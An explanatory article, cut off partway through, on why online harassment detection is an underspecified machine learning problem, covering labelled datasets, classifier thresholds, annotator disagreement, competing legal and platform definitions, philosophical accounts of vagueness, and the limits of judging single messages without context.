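# Underspecified Machine Learning Problems: The Case of Online Harassment

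## From a social concept to a trained classifier

Online harassment is abusive behaviour towards a person over the internet. It includes insults, threats, stalking and sexual harassment, and can come from one stranger or from a crowd. Large websites receive more messages than their moderators can read, so many use a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, to pick out those that look abusive. In the systems that became standard during the 2010s, developers collect messages that people have already judged and use a training procedure to derive a rule that reproduces those judgements, rather than writing the rule themselves.

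People have no settled standard for judging whether a message is harassment. Nearly everyone counts a death threat, but people disagree about a sarcastic remark, a crude joke between friends or an insult aimed back at a bully. A machine learning problem is underspecified when its definition does not determine the right answer for every case the system will handle. Harassment detection is an unusually well documented example, because researchers have published the questions they asked annotators (the people who judge the messages), the annotators' answers and the errors their classifiers made.

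### From spam filters to public datasets

Automated detection developed alongside spam filtering. Spertus (1997), in *Smokey*, described a filter for hostile emails, or "flames", sent to the owners of political websites. The program turned each message into 47 features, such as insults near the word "you", short commands and polite phrases, and a decision-tree learner derived rules from 720 messages. The rules recognised 18 of the 28 flames and 98% of the harmless messages in a further set of 460. A search for obscenities would have missed most of the flames, since only 12% contained any. Yet almost twenty years later Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues (2016), in *Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content*, reported that most commercial methods still used blacklists and search patterns, which miss deliberate misspellings and flag harmless uses of a listed word. Dinakar, Jones and colleagues,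 in *Common Sense Reasoning for Detection, Prevention, and Mitigation of Cyberbullying*, also drew a comparison with spam, calling cyberbullying as great a threat to young people's social networks as spam had once been to email.

By 2016, researchers mainly lacked labelled data. Bastidas, Dixon and colleagues (2016), in *Harassment detection*, released 2,398 labelled Reddit posts and described earlier work in the same line as having borrowed its techniques from spam filters. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, published a set almost fifty times as large, built by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. The paper dates the first machine learning work on harassment to 2009, overlooking Smokey. The collaboration between Wikimedia and Jigsaw led to Perspective API, a free service that other programs could query for a "toxicity" score, which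 Jigsaw used as a proxy for abusiveness. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, the service launched in 2017, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and figures in at least 241 research papers. Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*).

### How a classifier learns from labelled comments

The Wikipedia study followed a procedure that is still standard. Wulczyn and colleagues extracted 63 million comments from the discussion pages of English Wikipedia and selected about 116,000 for people to read. Fewer than 1% of comments in a random sample were attacks, too few to train a classifier, so the researchers added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. About 17% of the comments in that group were attacks. At least ten paid crowd workers read each comment and answered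 "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" A comment paired with its recorded answer is a labelled example.

The researchers then split the examples at random in the ratio 3:1:1. They trained the model on the largest part, used one of the smaller parts to compare different versions of it, and kept the other back for a final test. Accuracy on examples kept back in this way is called held-out accuracy. It helps detect a model that has merely memorised its training examples, since such a model would do badly on new ones. But it does not guard against faults that run through the whole collection, because the held-out comments come from the same website and were labelled by the same crowd.

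The best models in the study split each comment into runs of up to five characters, which work better than whole words when insults are spelled creatively. In the simplest version, every run has a numerical weight, and the weights of the runs in a comment combine into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that grows as the scores move further from the labels.

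To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold above which the system treats a comment as an attack. Any threshold will produce both false positives, which are harmless comments that the classifier flags, and false negatives, which are attacks that it misses. Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425, at which the two kinds of error were about equally common. Precision (the share of flagged comments that the annotators also considered attacks) and recall (the share of all attacks that the classifier flagged) were both 0.63, and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.34% of the harmless comments.

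Applied to 100,000 random comments, of which about 900 would be attacks, those rates mean roughly 570 attacks found, 330 missed and 340 harmless comments flagged. More than 99% of the decisions would match the annotators' labels. But a program that never flagged anything would also be correct 99% of the time, so researchers in this field report precision and recall and give little weight to accuracy. A higher threshold would flag fewer harmless comments but miss more attacks. The choice of threshold can't be made from the data alone, because it depends on what a site does with flagged comments. A site that deletes them automatically has reason to set the threshold high, while one that sends them to a moderator can set it lower.

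### Where the right answer comes from

All of these figures are calculated as if the labels were correct. For some tasks, anyone can check the labels. For example, 221 equals 13 × 17, so it is not prime, even if nine out of ten annotators say it is. Labels for other tasks can't be proved correct in this way but cause little trouble in practice. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of picking out the tiles of a picture that contain a traffic light, where a designer can describe fairly precisely what to look for.

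Measurement with an instrument suggests a reason to trust a vote among annotators. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, write each reading of a person's height as ĥₙ = h + εₙ, the true height plus an error. If the ruler has no systematic bias, the errors cancel and the average of many readings approaches h. Ten annotators would work like ten readings only if there were one true answer around which they erred, and for harassment nobody has an independent way to find it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that abstract concepts in general have no directly observable, universally agreed labels against which to check the measurements.

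Whether averaging helps therefore depends on why annotators disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) considers it reasonable to assume a single shared truth when disagreement comes mostly from difficult items. If it comes from stable differences between people, for instance over whether sarcasm is offensive at all, the assumption fails, and extra votes only measure more precisely how one group of annotators is split. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts how machine learning has traditionally treated disagreement as noise to be removed by voting, and how researchers increasingly question this practice. Wulczyn and colleagues had already conceded in 2016 that a comment may have "no single true class". Agreement among their annotators was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

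A good test result therefore shows how well the classifier predicts annotators' judgments. The same researchers had their classifier predict the verdict of ten annotators, and it did better on both of their measures than the pooled answers of three other annotators. Against five, the result was mixed. This is good evidence that the classifier can replace a small group of annotators, but not that the annotators were right. The researchers knew little about their 4,053 annotators and noted that they might read a comment differently from Wikipedia's own editors.

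### One comment, followed from concept to rule

Social scientists have long had to measure things that can't be observed directly, such as ideology or democracy, and they distinguish the stages of doing so. Wallach and colleagues adapt this social science framework to AI, and Hartmann and colleagues apply it to abuse detection. A concept is the everyday notion, whose boundaries are unclear. A construct is an explicit written definition of the concept. An operationalisation is the procedure that turns the construct into measurements. In harassment detection, this procedure produces labels, and training turns the labels into a learned rule.

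An editor on a Wikipedia discussion page might write, "Great edit, genius. Maybe leave this article to the grown-ups." Readers will disagree about whether this fits the concept of harassment. Some will see contempt meant to drive a newcomer away, while others will see ordinary grumbling between editors. If the site adopts the construct "a remark that insults a participant instead of addressing the edit", it excludes harsh criticism of the edit itself but leaves open whether mock praise is an insult.

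To put the definition into practice, the site must decide who will judge the comment, what instructions they will get, and whether they will see the messages before it. These choices can matter as much as the definition itself. Nobata and colleagues gave crowd workers a condensed version of the guidelines that Yahoo's trained raters used. Chance-corrected agreement on whether a comment was clean or abusive was 0.84 among the trained raters and 0.40 among the crowd workers.

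Suppose ten people judge the comment and four call it an attack. Under majority vote, its label is "not an attack". Bastidas and colleagues counted a post as harassing if 20% of raters thought so, though they also give the threshold as two raters out of five, which is 40%. Four votes in ten meets either threshold, so the same judgements would have produced the opposite label. Wulczyn and colleagues tried using the share of raters who called a comment an attack as its label, which here would be 0.4.

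The choice between vote shares and majority labels changes the score that training moves a comment towards. For a label y and a score s, Wulczyn and colleagues used the loss −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]. With a vote share of y = 0.4, the loss is lowest when s is also 0.4, so training pulls the score towards the division of opinion among annotators. With the majority label, y = 0, the loss keeps falling as s approaches 0, so training pushes the comment towards the same score as a friendly greeting. In every pairing they tested, the models trained on vote shares were better even at predicting the majority label.

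The learned rule comes last. It consists of weights that training has adjusted on this comment and tens of thousands of others, and it does not include the sentence about insulting a participant. If "genius" occurs mostly in sarcastic attacks in those comments, training will give its characters a weight that raises the score, and a later comment about a composer's genius may score slightly higher as a result.

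### Two gaps

Both the problem and the pipeline can be underspecified. The problem is underspecified when the definition and the labels do not settle what counts as harassment, as with the mock praise. The pipeline is the data, model design, training procedure and checks that together produce a classifier. It is underspecified when it could return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out examples but behave differently in use. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe this second situation as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

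Either gap can exist without the other. Suppose a developer trains a model to recognise prime numbers and takes all her examples, including the held-out ones, from the whole numbers between 10 and 48. In that range, the rule "not divisible by 2, 3 or 5" always agrees with the true definition. The two first differ at 49, which is 7 × 7. The definition of a prime is precise, but the developer cannot tell from perfect held-out accuracy which rule her model has learned. Suppose instead that a site owner draws up a fixed list of insults and uses training only to set how many of them a message must contain before the program flags it. If one number fits the labels best, every training run will return the same rule, but people will still disagree about whether the remark about the grown-ups is harassment.

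Trained harassment classifiers usually have both gaps, which are easy to confuse. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) stress in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that an underspecified pipeline can spoil a system even when the prediction problem fits its purpose well, so a better definition of harassment would not by itself produce a classifier that follows it. Rudner and Toner make a related distinction among the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy written into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does in use). Their scheme assumes that the designer knows what she wants, which is often not the case in harassment detection. The two gaps therefore need different remedies. Adding 49 to the training numbers rules out the shortcut, while the sarcastic comment requires someone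 to decide whether condescension counts as harassment.

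## The forms of online harassment and the limits of definition

Anyone who has to decide whether condescension counts as harassment needs something to compare it with. The clear cases are a natural place to start, and they take many forms:

- Direct insult: a stranger comments "You're disgusting" under a woman's photograph.
- Threat: "I know which train you take home. Watch your back."
- Sexual harassment: a man sends explicit pictures of himself to someone who never asked for them.
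- Publishing private details (doxxing): a reader posts a journalist's home address below an unpopular article.
- Impersonation: a pupil opens an account in a classmate's name and posts racist jokes from it.
- Persistent unwanted contact: a man writes every day to a former partner who has told him to stop.
- Mass pile-on: thousands of strangers send angry messages to a person who made one clumsy joke.
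- Hostility in polite words: "So brave of you to post photos at your size!"

A message can take more than one of these forms. Sharifirad and Matwin (2019), in *When a Tweet is Actually Sexist*, sorted tweets aimed at women into nine categories. In one example, the writer claims to have a list of names and demands $5,000 a month not to expose the people on it. The researchers first classified the tweet as stalking and later, in a simpler scheme, as a threat to reveal information, though most readers would also call it blackmail.

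### The search for a common feature

Rude words are the easiest feature for a program to detect, but they are a poor guide to harassment. Most of the hostile emails that Spertus studied in the 1990s contained no obscenity. Sharifirad and Matwin had a category for sexism without swear words, and one of their examples is the proverb about the wise woman who builds her house and the foolish one who tears it down. Many readers would not call that harassment. Many rude messages are also harmless. In *Analyzing and learning the language for different types of harassment*, Rezvan, Shekarpour and colleagues (2019) collected tweets that each contained at least one word from a list of offensive terms. Their annotators judged only 3,119 of 24,189 (about 13%) to be harassing. People swear among friends, when quoting others and, as Hemphill (2018) points out in *More Specificity, More Attention to Social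 Context*, in response to threats against themselves.

Repetition distinguishes stalking from a single unwelcome message, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for harassment. Most people would consider a single death threat harassment, while daily texts from a sister are usually welcome.

Intent to hurt is no more reliable as a test for harassment. An infatuated admirer may harass someone with a hundred messages, all kindly meant. The harasser in the UK Supreme Court case *Hayes v Willoughby* (2013) thought he was exposing a criminal. Michael Willoughby spent years accusing Timothy Hayes, who had run the company he used to work for, of fraud and tax evasion. He did not write to Hayes, but he wrote to the police, government departments and the Official Receiver, who deals with bankruptcies. He exchanged at least 400 communications with the Official Receiver alone. The trial judge found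 that Willoughby was partly motivated by personal dislike but sincerely believed the accusations. The judge still considered his conduct harassment, because Willoughby knew that the allegations would reach Hayes and distress him. Conversely, a critic may write a review to hurt a novelist without harassing her.

Many victims of harassment are distressed, but a politician whose staff delete the abuse may never see it, and a pupil may not yet know about a fake account in their name. An honest rejection letter can also cause distress without being harassment. Not every harasser attacks a group protected by discrimination law, such as a race or religion. For example, a man who hounds his former business partner may have no interest in the partner's race or religion. A slur against a whole religion, posted to nobody in particular, is closer to hate speech than to harassment.

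Combining the features does not solve the problem. A definition that required all five would exclude nearly every example above, while a definition that required only one of them would include the sister, the critic and the rejection letter.

### Four definitions and three borderline cases

In England and Wales, the *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* prohibits a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment if the person responsible knows, or ought to know, that it does. They ought to know if a reasonable person with the same information would think the conduct was harassment. A course of conduct against one person must involve at least two occasions. Parliament left "harassment" almost undefined, adding only that it includes causing alarm or distress. In *Hayes*, Lord Sumption described it as persistent, deliberate, unreasonable and oppressive conduct that targets another person and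 causes alarm, fear or distress.

Platforms write their own rules on harassment. Meta's *Bullying and harassment* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads lists threats, releasing personally identifiable information and "unwanted malicious contact". It protects private individuals more than public figures, so that people can criticise those in the news. According to Newser's *Facebook Moves Against Bullying Campaigns, Adds Celebrity Protection*, the company decided in 2021 to remove messages in a mass campaign even if they would otherwise be allowed. It warned in *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021) that it would need more information or context to enforce this.

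Surveys of online harassment count victims' experiences. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks people whether they have experienced any of six things online: offensive name-calling, purposeful embarrassment, physical threats, stalking, sexual harassment, or harassment over a sustained period. Respondents decide for themselves whether their experiences fit these categories. Two of the categories use the word "harassment", which the list is supposed to define.

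Rezvan and colleagues needed a definition that annotators could apply to one tweet at a time. They divided harassment into five types (sexual, racial, appearance-related, intellectual and political) and defined harassing language as offensive language in a post that contains profanity or is strongly impolite, rude, vulgar or threatening. They conceded that the definitions in this field are "highly subjective and overlap".

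Three borderline cases show how much these definitions differ. In the first, a stranger sends someone a vulgar insult and never writes again. In the second, a man sends his former partner a friendly "Hope work goes well today!" every morning for three months after she told him to stop. In the third, two hundred strangers each send a teacher one courteous message suggesting that she resign, all on the same evening.

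| Case | *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* | Meta | Pew Research Center | Rezvan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vulgar insult | No: only one occasion | Depends on the severity and on whether the target is a public figure | Yes: offensive name-calling | Yes: vulgar language |
| Friendly messages every day after a request to stop | Probably yes | Unclear: unwanted, but perhaps not malicious | Yes, if she regards it as stalking or sustained harassment | No: nothing rude or threatening |
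| Two hundred courteous calls to resign | No for each sender, perhaps yes for an organiser | Possibly, if it is a mass campaign and Meta can establish that | Only if she thinks it fits one of the six items | No: nothing rude or threatening |

The organiser in the third case could be liable because the Act also attributes conduct to a person who encourages or arranges it. An organiser who recruited the senders might therefore have acted on many occasions, although each sender acted once.

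These definitions differ mostly because they serve different purposes. A breach of the Act can lead to six months in prison, so judges apply it only to serious conduct. Pew wants to know what people have experienced, and Meta wants to leave room for criticism of the powerful. Rezvan and colleagues wanted a definition that an annotator could apply to the text of a single post. None of these aims is mistaken, but a classifier that does well by one definition may do badly by another.

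All four definitions also rely on another word that is difficult to judge, such as "oppressive", "malicious", "offensive" or "rude". Someone who can't decide whether "leave this article to the grown-ups" is harassment will probably find it just as hard to decide whether it is malicious.

### Why a complete definition is hard to find

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein gave one explanation of why some concepts resist definition. He concluded that board games, card games and ball games share no single feature, only overlapping similarities, much as relatives may have the same nose or the same walk without any one trait being common to the whole family. Harassment fits this description fairly well. An insult and a threat both use hostile words, a threat and a published address can both make someone afraid to go home, and publishing an address often sets off a pile-on.

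If harassment is a family resemblance concept, learning it from examples, as machine learning does, is more promising than looking for a formula. But any two messages resemble each other in some respect. The sister's daily texts resemble the former partner's, and a collection of examples does not by itself show which resemblances matter.

Friedrich Waismann identified a different problem in his essay "Verifiability" (1945). Suppose that a substance looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new kind of radiation. People did not have such a substance in mind when they defined gold. Waismann used the term "open texture" to mean that however carefully people define a term for things in the world, they may meet a case they did not foresee. He distinguished it from ordinary vagueness, which a more precise rule can reduce.

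The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park clearly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that lawmakers who did not foresee the toy car have also not decided whether they care more about quiet in the park or about children's pleasure. Consulting their original aim therefore may not help.

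The rules on harassment have had to change in much the same way. Parliament amended the 1997 Act in 2012 to create a separate offence of stalking and listed examples, including monitoring someone's internet use and publishing material that purports to come from them. Scottish law now has a separate provision for domestic abuse, under which conduct on a single occasion can amount to harassment. Facebook's distinction between public and private people also proved too simple. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that the company would count journalists and activists as "involuntary" public figures and give them more protection, because they are in the public eye for their work rather than their public personas. Facebook had to weigh people's freedom to criticize this group against the group's need for protection, which the earlier rule had not handled well.

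Disagreement can also persist over cases that everyone has foreseen. W. B. Gallie, in "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), argued that people will always dispute the proper use of terms such as "art" and "democracy", and can have good reasons on every side. These terms express approval and cover many qualities, so people who rank the qualities differently will apply the terms differently. Gallie was writing about terms of praise, but his account plausibly extends to "harassment", which is a term of condemnation. Hemphill holds that harassment is fundamentally about the power to make someone feel powerless, and she warns that demands for civility can silence marginalised people whose anger is justified. A moderator who thinks of harassment as a breach of good manners would disagree with her about who is the harasser in a heated exchange, even if they had both read every message. Neither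 more examples nor a more detailed rule that favoured one side would settle that disagreement.

### Vagueness as a design problem

A developer still has to choose a boundary. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that how AI developers make such choices depends on what they take vagueness to be. They use the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Unwanted messages raise the same puzzle. One message is not persistent contact and five hundred are, but no particular message seems to make the difference.

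According to epistemicism, a sharp boundary exists but people do not know where it lies. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with preference learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour. A developer who thinks this way will collect more judgements to try to find the boundary. The connection is looser than Dobbe and colleagues suggest, because Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of epistemicism, holds that people cannot know where such boundaries lie. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect that more data will reveal them.

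A second view, which Dobbe and colleagues call ontic incomparabilism, is that there is no objective basis for preferring one boundary to another. They associate it with the idea that human values are too varied for any single scheme, and with people who refuse certain systems altogether. In moderation, this view could lead a community to reject automatic filtering because any filter would impose one group's values on the rest.

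Under semantic indeterminism, what counts as harassment depends on a community's agreement, so two communities can define harassment differently without either being wrong. Editors on a blunt technical forum and members of a support group for teenagers might reasonably label "leave this to the grown-ups" differently. Dobbe and colleagues link this view to research on fairness, which has produced many definitions of bias and tools for reducing it. They object that the view only postpones the problem, since someone still has to decide whose usage the system will follow.

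Dobbe and colleagues base their own proposal on the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable in importance, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Suppose a site is choosing between a rule that shields newcomers from contempt and a rule that lets experienced editors be blunt. If the two rules were exactly equal in value, a slight improvement to one would make it the better choice. If people still can't rank them after the improvement, the rules were not equal to begin with. Dobbe and colleagues call this a hard choice. Because the options affect people differently, they regard it as a political decision that cannot be made by calculation alone.

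Dobbe and colleagues describe four points at which developers face such choices. When developers frame the task, they must include enough people to make the result legitimate and still reach a decision. When they choose the model's inputs, they may leave out something important or represent it badly. When they optimise the system, they must check both that it meets its specification and that it works where people use it. Once the system is running, people need some way to leave or object. Dobbe and colleagues particularly value dissent, meaning feedback that challenges the specification itself. For example, a user might complain that a filter should not treat reclaimed slurs as abuse. If no consensus emerges, the developers should remain open to not building the system.

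In an earlier version of the paper, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) discussed a dispute about Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union had used it to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs. People of colour made up 40% of the false matches, which the organisation considered disproportionate. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold lower than it recommended for high-risk uses. The two sides disagreed partly about how the system performed and partly about whether safety should mean performance at the recommended settings or protection for anyone the system might affect. A website and its users could have the same argument about the threshold of a harassment classifier.

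This framework mainly helps identify decisions that developers might otherwise make without noticing. Dobbe and colleagues present it as conceptual and do not test it on a working system. It also offers little guidance on how to decide if the affected groups still disagree after all of them have given their views, except that the developers may have to abandon the project.

### Is complete specification impossible?

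Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a stronger claim, which is that nobody can specify harm completely, whatever method they use. Harassment is a kind of harm, so the claim would apply to it as well. Young argues for it with information theory. Let O be the true answer for each case, harmful or not harmful, and let I be the information in a specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone consults the specification. If 1% of comments are harassment, the entropy is about 0.08 bits per comment, and if half of them are, it is 1 bit. The mutual information I(O;I) is the part of this uncertainty that the specification removes:

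I(O;I) = H(O) − H(O|I)

Young's theorem is that some uncertainty always remains when the truth about harm is "external" to the specification. Formally, I(O;I) < H(O), or equivalently H(O|I) > 0, where H(O|I) is the remaining uncertainty.

Young sketches a proof by contradiction. O is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. But a perfect specification would determine O completely, so it would lack none of this information. Young concludes that no perfect specification exists.

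Whether the proof works depends on what "external" means. If it means that the truth contains information missing from the specification, the first step already requires H(O|I) to be greater than zero, so the proof is circular. If it means only that the truth does not depend on the specification, the first step does not follow. For example, whether a number is prime does not depend on anyone's program, yet the divisibility shortcut removes all uncertainty about whether a number from 10 to 48 is prime (about 0.86 bits, since 11 of the 39 are).

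Young could reply that "harm" is ambiguous in a way that "prime" is not. Young defines a measure of this ambiguity, semantic entropy, as H(S) = −Σ P(m) log P(m), where P(m) is the share of people who give the word the meaning m. If half of a population thought harassment had to be repeated and the other half did not, the semantic entropy would be 1 bit. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment with the truth when semantic entropy is above zero, arguing that ambiguity makes H(O) positive, which in turn makes I(O;I) smaller than H(O). But a positive H(O) does not imply that I(O;I) is smaller. For example, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a clear photograph of the coin conveys the whole bit.

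The two halves of the paper also fit together badly. The theorem treats O as a function that gives every case exactly one right answer. If "harassment" has several legitimate meanings, there is no single such function that a specification could fail to capture. A site can adopt one of those meanings as its construct, and its rules may or may not capture it.

Young's proposed measure of safety, the ratio I(O;I)/H(O), is flawed. Higher values are supposed to indicate better alignment, but mutual information measures how well one thing can be inferred from another, not whether the two agree. A filter that removed every harmless comment and kept every harassing one would score a perfect 1. Young also describes the inequality I(O;I) ≤ H(O) as testable, but it holds for any two discrete variables, so no experiment could refute it.

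The informal argument that leads up to the theorem is more convincing. To show that a list of harms is incomplete, someone has to identify a harm that is not on it, which requires a judgement independent of the list. A defender of the list can always answer that the new case is not harmful. Studying the list alone will therefore never prove it complete, and new harms may appear after the list is finished. This argument is close to Waismann's point about open texture. It is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have a complete definition, but it does not show that every definition must fail on the cases a site actually receives. Young acknowledges that others could challenge the proof's assumptions about formal systems and external truth.

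### The case for working definitions

An incomplete definition may still be good enough to use. Hemphill accepts that people sort behaviour into "fuzzy, flexible, leaky bins" and that no classification suits everyone, but she argues for more specific definitions because designers who name the behaviour they want to prevent can understand why a measure works and adapt it when people get around it. For example, a ban on profanity does not distinguish between "threatens violence" and "swears while describing a threat", which need different responses.

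She also wants designers to consider the social structures around a message, including who has power over whom and what a platform's features encourage. This helps with some borderline cases. For example, "Leave this article to the grown-ups" is more likely to drive someone away if a long-standing administrator writes it to a newcomer than the other way around.

Sharifirad and Matwin's results give this approach mixed support. They asked thirteen people to sort 50 tweets into their original nine categories, and chance-corrected agreement was only 0.30. After they merged the categories into five and revised the instructions, it rose to 0.70. Some of that improvement was to be expected, since people have fewer ways to disagree with fewer categories. The raters had also asked for facts that no list of categories could supply, such as whether a tweet was a reply and whom it was addressing. Specific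 categories can also contain far too few examples to train a classifier. Of the roughly 3,000 tweets the researchers collected, only two fell under threats to steal or reveal information.

Courts provide stronger evidence that people can work with a vague standard. A textbook from Oxford University Press describes the 1997 Act as "widely drawn", yet judges apply it regularly. Lord Sumption called harassment "an ordinary English word with a well understood meaning". *Protection from Harassment Act 1997 (PHA)*, a law firm's guide by Humphreys, quotes an earlier case in which Lord Nicholls wrote that courts are "well able to recognise the boundary" between unattractive and oppressive conduct.

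*Hayes* shows that this can work well but takes a lot of effort. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, nobody disputed that Willoughby had harassed Hayes. The remaining question was whether he could rely on the Act's exception for conduct pursued "for the purpose of preventing or detecting crime". The trial judge thought his sincere belief was enough. The Court of Appeal disagreed, distinguishing the purpose of the conduct from Willoughby's own purpose. Lord Sumption rejected that distinction and held that a person can claim such a purpose only if he has thought about the evidence with some minimum of rationality. Willoughby had stopped doing so in June 2007, when the Official Receiver reported that the accusations were unfounded. The word "rationality" does not appear in the exception. The judges had to work out what the rule required in a situation its wording did not settle,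 much as Hart described.

They could do this because they had the whole history of the dispute, heard arguments from both sides and had to give reasons that a higher court could review. The litigation took years. A moderation system has to judge enormous numbers of messages and usually has far less information about each one. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta describes bullying and harassment as "highly personal by nature", which makes them harder to detect automatically than other violations, and it also relies on user reports.

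## What the text of a single message leaves out

Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. She never replied, and each time she blocked him, he opened a new account and wrote again. Some of his messages wished her dead or suggested that he was watching her. Others were greetings such as "Good morning sweetheart", which the US Supreme Court described in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) as "utterly prosaic" except that they came from a total stranger.

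A moderator who saw only "Good morning sweetheart" could not tell whether it came from a husband or from Counterman. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective API scored a short text without any information about the sender, the target or the conversation. Most systems still judge comments in isolation, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026), so they lack information about who sent a message, to whom, after what, how often and with what intent. A program whose only input is the text has to give identical texts the same answer, even when one of these facts changes which answer is right.

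### The lowest possible error

The cost of this limitation has an exact formula. Let p(x) be the probability that a message with the text x is harassment, taken over all the occasions on which people send that text. A text-only rule must treat all those occasions alike. If it flags x, it is wrong in a share 1 − p(x) of cases, and if it lets x through, it is wrong in a share p(x). The best it can do is choose the smaller of the two. The lowest possible error is therefore the average of this smaller number over all texts, weighted by how often people send each one:

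lowest error = E[min(p(x), 1 − p(x))]

Statisticians call this the Bayes error. No amount of training data or model improvement can bring a text-only classifier's error below it. It is zero only if each text is either always harassment or never harassment.

Suppose people send the message "I know where you live" 1,000 times. Of the 700 sent to friends, 2% (14) are harassing, and of the 300 sent to strangers, 60% (180) are. In total, 194 are harassing, so p(x), the probability that a message with this text is harassing, is 0.194. The best rule that uses only the text never flags the message, and it makes 194 errors. A rule that also uses the relationship can flag only the messages to strangers. It misses the 14 harassing messages to friends and wrongly flags 120 harmless messages to strangers, for a total of 134 errors.

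The text-only rule flags nothing, so it misses all 194 harassing messages but never accuses anyone wrongly. The second rule catches 180 of them but also flags 120 harmless messages. It makes 60 fewer errors in total, but a site that considered a wrongful flag more than one and a half times as bad as a missed threat would still prefer the text-only rule.

Relevant information lowers the minimum error only if it changes the best answer for some of the messages. If only 40% of the messages to strangers were harassing, there would be 134 harassing messages in total. Strangers would still be twenty times as likely as friends to receive one, but fewer than half of the messages in each group would be harassing. The best rule would therefore let every message through and make 134 errors, whether or not it used the relationship.

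The value of p(x) also depends on which definition of harassment the site has adopted.

### When no single message is harassment

More facts about each message will not help if the harassment consists of many messages together. If the two hundred courteous messages calling on a teacher to resign had instead gone to two hundred different teachers, there would have been no pile-on. Yet a classifier that labeled every message correctly might label them all harmless in both cases, so its output could not be used to tell the two cases apart. The mistake is in the unit of classification, which is the thing the system labels.

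A developer might try to solve this by adding the number of recent messages to the input. The classifier could then let the first forty-nine messages through and flag the fiftieth, even though its sender had done no more than the others. The count alone would also not distinguish a pile-on from two hundred birthday wishes.

It would make more sense to judge everything a person receives over some period as a whole. Developers would then need labelled examples of entire episodes, but the datasets described so far label only single messages. They would also have to choose how long the period should be and how many messages are too many, which brings back the puzzle of the heap. The site could also respond differently, perhaps by restricting who can write to the teacher for a few days without deleting any message or punishing any sender.

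Identifying stalking requires looking at the whole series of messages one person sends another, as the law already does. According to U.S. Courts' *Facts and Case Summary*, prosecutors charged Counterman under a Colorado statute against repeatedly communicating with someone in a way that causes serious emotional distress. Counterman kept opening new accounts, so a system that grouped messages by account would have split his series into several shorter ones.

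### Intent

Two people can send the same words to the same person and mean different things by them. Platforms often treat intent as important. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content on social media* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) compared platform policies with research on detecting abuse. Instagram's rules, for example, allowed people to share hate speech to challenge it, if they made that intent clear. By contrast, the classifier ToxicBERT flagged "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat.

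The researchers reviewed 42 papers that introduced datasets of abusive content. Twenty (47.6%) mentioned intent in their annotation guidelines, 15 (35.7%) gave annotators some context, and 14 asked them to identify the target. Only three did all of these. At least five papers therefore mentioned intent without giving annotators any context from which to infer it. The counts cover only what each paper reported, so they may leave out unpublished instructions, but they also include papers that mentioned intent only once, in a definition.

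They also reviewed 168 papers on detection, looking for ten kinds of information that might help reveal intent, such as the conversation, the user's profile and the network of contacts. The most common kind, data about the user, appeared in only 16 papers. No paper used more than six of the ten. The review ends in early 2024, so it largely predates the use of large language models for moderation.

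Wang and colleagues recommend showing annotators more context and telling them about the platform's norms. Detectors should use context and the platform's policy, and explain their decisions. Platforms should combine detectors with user reports, and should sometimes ask people their purpose before they post. This question might make a careless user reconsider, but a determined harasser has a reason to lie.

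These proposals matter most where a policy uses intent as a criterion for abuse, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some approaches use the effects of abuse instead. The law doesn't always require a hostile purpose either. In *Counterman*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that recklessness is enough to convict someone of making threats. Prosecutors don't have to show that the sender wanted to frighten anyone, but they still need evidence from outside the message that he disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening.

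### How context changes people's judgements

Researchers have tested the effect of one kind of context, the preceding conversation, by asking people to judge the same messages with and without it. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two groups of annotators. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%), nine of which seemed toxic only in context.

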